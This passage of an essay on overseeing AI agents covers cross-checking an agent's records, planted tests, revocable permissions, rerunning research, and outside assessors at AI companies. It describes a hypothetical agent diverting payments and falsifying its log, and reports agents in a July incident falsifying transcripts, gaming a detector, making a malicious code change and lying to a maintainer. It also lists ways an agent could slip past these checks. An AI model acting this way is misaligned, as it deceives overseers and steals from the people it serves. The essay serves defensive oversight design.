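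In one week, 100 chairs arrive at $80 each, 50 desks at $240 and 200 lamps at $25. The agent pays for the chairs and desks but sends the $5,000 for the lamps to an account nobody approved. It leaves that payment out of its log and records a payment to the lamp supplier that it never made.

| Payee | Agent's log | Bank ledger | Supplier receipts | Stock count at agreed prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
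| Chair supplier | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Desk supplier | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Lamp supplier | $5,000 | None | None | $5,000 |
| Unapproved account | None | $5,000 | None | None |
| Total | $25,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |

Comparing the log's total with the bank's would reveal nothing. If the account held $60,000 on Monday, both records give a balance of $35,000 on Friday. The accountant has to match individual entries in both directions. Looking up each log entry in the bank's record exposes the invented payment, and looking up each bank entry in the log exposes the omitted one. The lamp supplier's statement, which still shows a debt of $5,000, confirms that something is wrong.

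To hide the omitted payment, somebody would have to falsify the bank ledger as well as the log. Hiding the invented one would also take a false receipt from the lamp supplier. One corrupt channel isn't enough for either, so the design meets the goal for q = 1 on this claim. Other losses would still get through:

| What happens | Why the comparison finds nothing | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 lamps arrive, but the supplier and a warehouse clerk both record 200 | Two channels are corrupt | $1,250 |
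| The agent talks the buying department into paying $40 a lamp | Every record is true | $3,000 |
| The agent overpays 200 invoices by $49 each, and the accountant ignores gaps under $50 | Each gap is within the tolerance | $9,800 |
| The agent pays from an account the accountant doesn't know about | No channel covers it | Whatever the account holds |

Adding up small gaps over the month would catch the overpayments. The inflated lamp price is harder to catch, because the claim covers only what price was agreed, not whether that price was sensible.

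### Missing records, planted errors and the power to stop

If the bank's data for Thursday doesn't arrive, the accountant must not assume that no payments were made that day. Each source should send a numbered record every day, even if it only states that nothing happened. A missing number then raises an alarm, though it doesn't prove wrongdoing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* advises auditors to report a lost log as a record-keeping failure in its own right, and to name the record that would have settled the question.

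The accountant can test the comparison by planting errors, such as by moving an ordinary-looking sum to another of the shop's accounts without telling the agent. The comparison should flag the transfer as a bank entry with no match in the log. If the accountant plants two such errors a week for a year and the comparison catches them all, the accountant can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of errors of that kind. As with a watermark, the agent must not be able to recognize the tests.

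*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* outlines a broader trial of its method, which its researchers have not yet run. They would start with complete records that contain known violations, then delete fields or whole records, or shorten the agent's log and sign it again. They would measure correct verdicts, correct findings that the evidence is insufficient, false accusations, and the time each check takes. Anyone who installs the payment design could run the same trial before relying on it.

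Detecting a bad payment on Friday doesn't bring back money that left on Monday. Accountants commonly have one person approve a payment and another make it. Similarly, a manager could approve payees and amounts in a system the agent doesn't control, and the bank could check that approval before sending money. This would have blocked the payment to the unapproved account. Approving payments in batches may be safer than confirming each one, because a person who clicks "yes" all day may stop reading.

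The accountant also needs a way to stop the agent without its cooperation. Suppose the agent's permission to pay through the bank expires every evening, and the accountant renews it only after receiving a completed comparison. If the agent blocks the comparison, its permission lapses and it can't make payments. A late record will sometimes delay a payment to a supplier, so the shop needs a way to pay urgent bills manually.

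### A research agent has no balance sheet

Now suppose the agent does AI research. It tries different ways of training a small language model and reports that a new method cuts the error rate from 10% to 8%. The comparison with plants and banks is weaker here in three ways.

An overseer can check financial records by matching money that leaves one account with money that arrives in another. Error rates have no equivalent check, but records of computing time are a partial substitute. If the software that assigns jobs to machines shows 190 hours of use and the agent's log covers only 150, the overseer can ask about the other 40, which may include failed experiments. Leaving these out can make a report misleading even if every number in it is genuine. If a new method makes no difference and each trial has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck, an agent that runs 20 trials has a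 64% chance of finding at least one to report.

The number of hours used also doesn't show what the machines were calculating. An agent could run a different experiment from the one it logged and use the same amount of time.

The state itself is partly a matter of judgement. Questions such as whether a comparison was fair or a model is becoming dangerous may not have one right answer, unlike the question of whether a payment reached the lamp supplier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together.

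METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, with access to a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Better records would not necessarily have settled whether the models had crossed it.

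Finally, the agent may know about the detector and adapt to it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 expected a scorer to look for the first appearance of the flag in each transcript. Wijk and colleagues found that some warned newcomers not to look at their own flags, to keep the flags out of their transcripts. Agents whose transcripts already contained the flag sometimes took on the experiments most likely to ruin a run. Faulty sensors don't adapt to alarm rules, and most human attackers can't assign hundreds of copies of themselves to work around them.

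The agent was wrong about how the detector worked, since OpenAI's scorer never read the transcripts, but an overseer can't count on the agent making that mistake. The design should still work if the agent knows every rule and lacks only the secret details, such as which experiments somebody will check.

### What an overseer of research can still check

An overseer can rerun an experiment on a machine the agent can't reach, using the code and data the agent submitted and test questions the agent has never seen. The overseer should choose which experiments to rerun at random, after the agent has handed in its results. If 5 of 100 results are false, rerunning 10 gives a 42% chance of including at least one false result, and rerunning 45 gives a 95% chance.

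An exact match is possible for some software. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* reports that a fresh installation reproduced the full output of a small test "byte for byte". The test scores methods for spotting agents with more permissions than they need. But training a model usually involves random choices, so a second team would repeat the run several times and check whether the reported result falls within the normal range.

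Rerunning a test can confirm a score without showing what the score measures. In that test, one method had an overall F1 score of 0.654, but its scores on the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. A rule that flagged every agent scored 0.601 overall. On one source, a rule that looked only at the order of the permissions scored 1.000, so a high score there reflected how the data was built. An overseer should therefore ask for separate results for each data source and for a trivial method's scores to compare them with.

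Other parts of a research agent's work, such as file downloads and messages, also leave outside records that an overseer can check much as the accountant checks payments. But even with a second record, somebody still has to interpret the text to apply a broad rule such as "disclose no identifying information."

### The reader is part of the channel

Accurate records can still mislead an overseer if the AI system that reads them for the overseer misreports their contents. This happened on a small scale in the July investigation, where GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, read most of the evidence.

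Wijk and colleagues had little choice, because they had six days and roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and about 32 working years to read them all.

AI agents did the reading, often managing teams of other agents, and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The search that found 96 falsified transcripts missed others, including one from the agent that had started the main message board.

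How the AI readers handled the malicious change to Hugging Face's code repository is more worrying. The first reader did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptively labeled. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that either reader had lied, but acknowledge that they might not have noticed if one had.

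Using several kinds of reader would reduce this risk. An overseer could combine simple searches that involve no model with models from different developers, including older ones that are less capable but easier to trust. As with sensors, the benefit shrinks if the readers miss the same things.

The overseer can also test the readers by mixing known falsifications into the transcripts they receive. Some should make an agent look bad, since an AI reader might understand a forged entry and still describe it too kindly.

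Human spot checks need passages picked at random. A person who reads only the excerpts an AI reader selected can judge whether they support its conclusions, but can't discover what it left out. If 2% of the transcripts the AI called clean contain a falsification, a person who thoroughly checks 50 of them has about a 64% chance of finding at least one, and checking 150 raises the chance to about 95%. But if each transcript takes 50 hours to check, even 50 would take more than a working year. Checking shorter random passages is more practical, though it will mostly catch widespread falsification.

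Wijk and colleagues expect that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes their AI readers made. That is a reason to give people more time after a serious incident and to protect the raw transcripts so that others can read them later.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

A company that runs the agent, keeps its records, hires the people who read them and publishes the conclusion controls every channel through which the public learns about the agent. Outside assessors can reduce that control. Until recently, companies often brought them in to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

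In October 2026, Anthropic started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic lets evaluators see it and publish reasoned conclusions. The update also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports.

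OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
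|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Company's control over publication | Can redact non-public information | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |
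| What the assessor may disclose | That redactions occurred and whether findings depend on them | How redactions affect its conclusions | What access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed |

The last row matters most for the design goal. Readers can allow for a redaction if they know about it. Apollo Research uses the term "meta-transparency" for its right to explain the limits on its work. That right lets it tell readers of a published report that something is missing, just as a numbered daily record lets the accountant notice a gap.

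In its first assessment under the new arrangement, METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. Outsiders know that this evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of it. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will also receive the complete report.

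Conversations with staff are harder to use. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

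Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that such conversations "help you find your blind spots". She also criticized the work's narrow scope and the lack of access to OpenAI's internal chat system. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the program falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

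The investigation of the July incident had tighter limits. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. These didn't cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal inquiry had worked. The investigators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had also closed off to its own researchers. Critics objected to the short period covered and the fixed list of questions. Some argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators back.

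These limits affected what the investigators could find. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for use of the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set. The investigators write that both return visits substantially deepened their understanding of the incident. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the larger set, but an assessor who depends on the company to choose the evidence may never learn that a better set exists. Future terms should let assessors run their own searches on the original store.

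Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the arrangement more fundamentally. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor in the same way. METR has still published conclusions that companies may not have welcomed, including its doubts about Anthropic's threshold. Legal rights of access would protect such work better than the companies' goodwill does.

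An assessor can also publish too late to help. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit. If the delay has no fixed end, the public can't tell whether a company is still fixing the problem or suppressing the finding.

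### Cost, privacy, false alarms and total control

The payment design is cheap because the bank, the suppliers and the warehouse already keep the records it needs. Research costs more to check. If all experiments cost the same, rerunning 45 out of 100 adds almost half to the computing bill. An overseer can save money by rerunning every result that a major decision depends on and only a small random sample of the rest. The agent must not know in advance which results are in the sample.

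Privacy is a fair objection to keeping copies of everything an agent reads and writes. The accountant needs only payees, amounts, dates and a reference number, so the second record can leave out the agent's correspondence. Hashing the amounts with a secret key shared by the parties that do the matching would hide them from everyone else. If no key were used, anyone could hash every likely amount and look for a match. Transcripts are harder to protect, because the words that reveal misconduct may appear next to a customer's private details. Letting a small group of approved readers see the transcripts on secure machines is a reasonable compromise, provided the company doesn't choose all the readers.

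Frequent false alarms can make people ignore a real one. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 payments a month and 2% fail to match for innocent reasons, such as a slow bank transfer. That is 240 false alarms a year, perhaps alongside a single theft. If waiting two days before raising an alarm resolves 90% of these mismatches, 24 false alarms remain. The agent might exploit the delay, so a payment to an unapproved account should raise the alarm immediately. The agent also shouldn't be responsible for explaining mismatches. It could create harmless ones on purpose until the accountant relaxes the rules.

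Comparing records doesn't help if the agent can corrupt every channel, because it can then make all the records agree. Part of the July evidence may have been open to such tampering. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained control of the computers that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages, but they can't rule it out. Copying the messages to another organization as they arrived would have removed most of that doubt.

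Records that people make by hand are harder for software to reach, though an agent can still lie to those people, as one did to a project maintainer in the UK tests. The shop can keep the agent from contacting the warehouse staff and have an outsider count the stock. It can also limit how much the agent could take before anyone checks. With a bank limit of $10,000 a day and a stock count every Friday, an agent that had corrupted all the other records could divert at most $50,000 in a five-day week before someone compared the count with the books.
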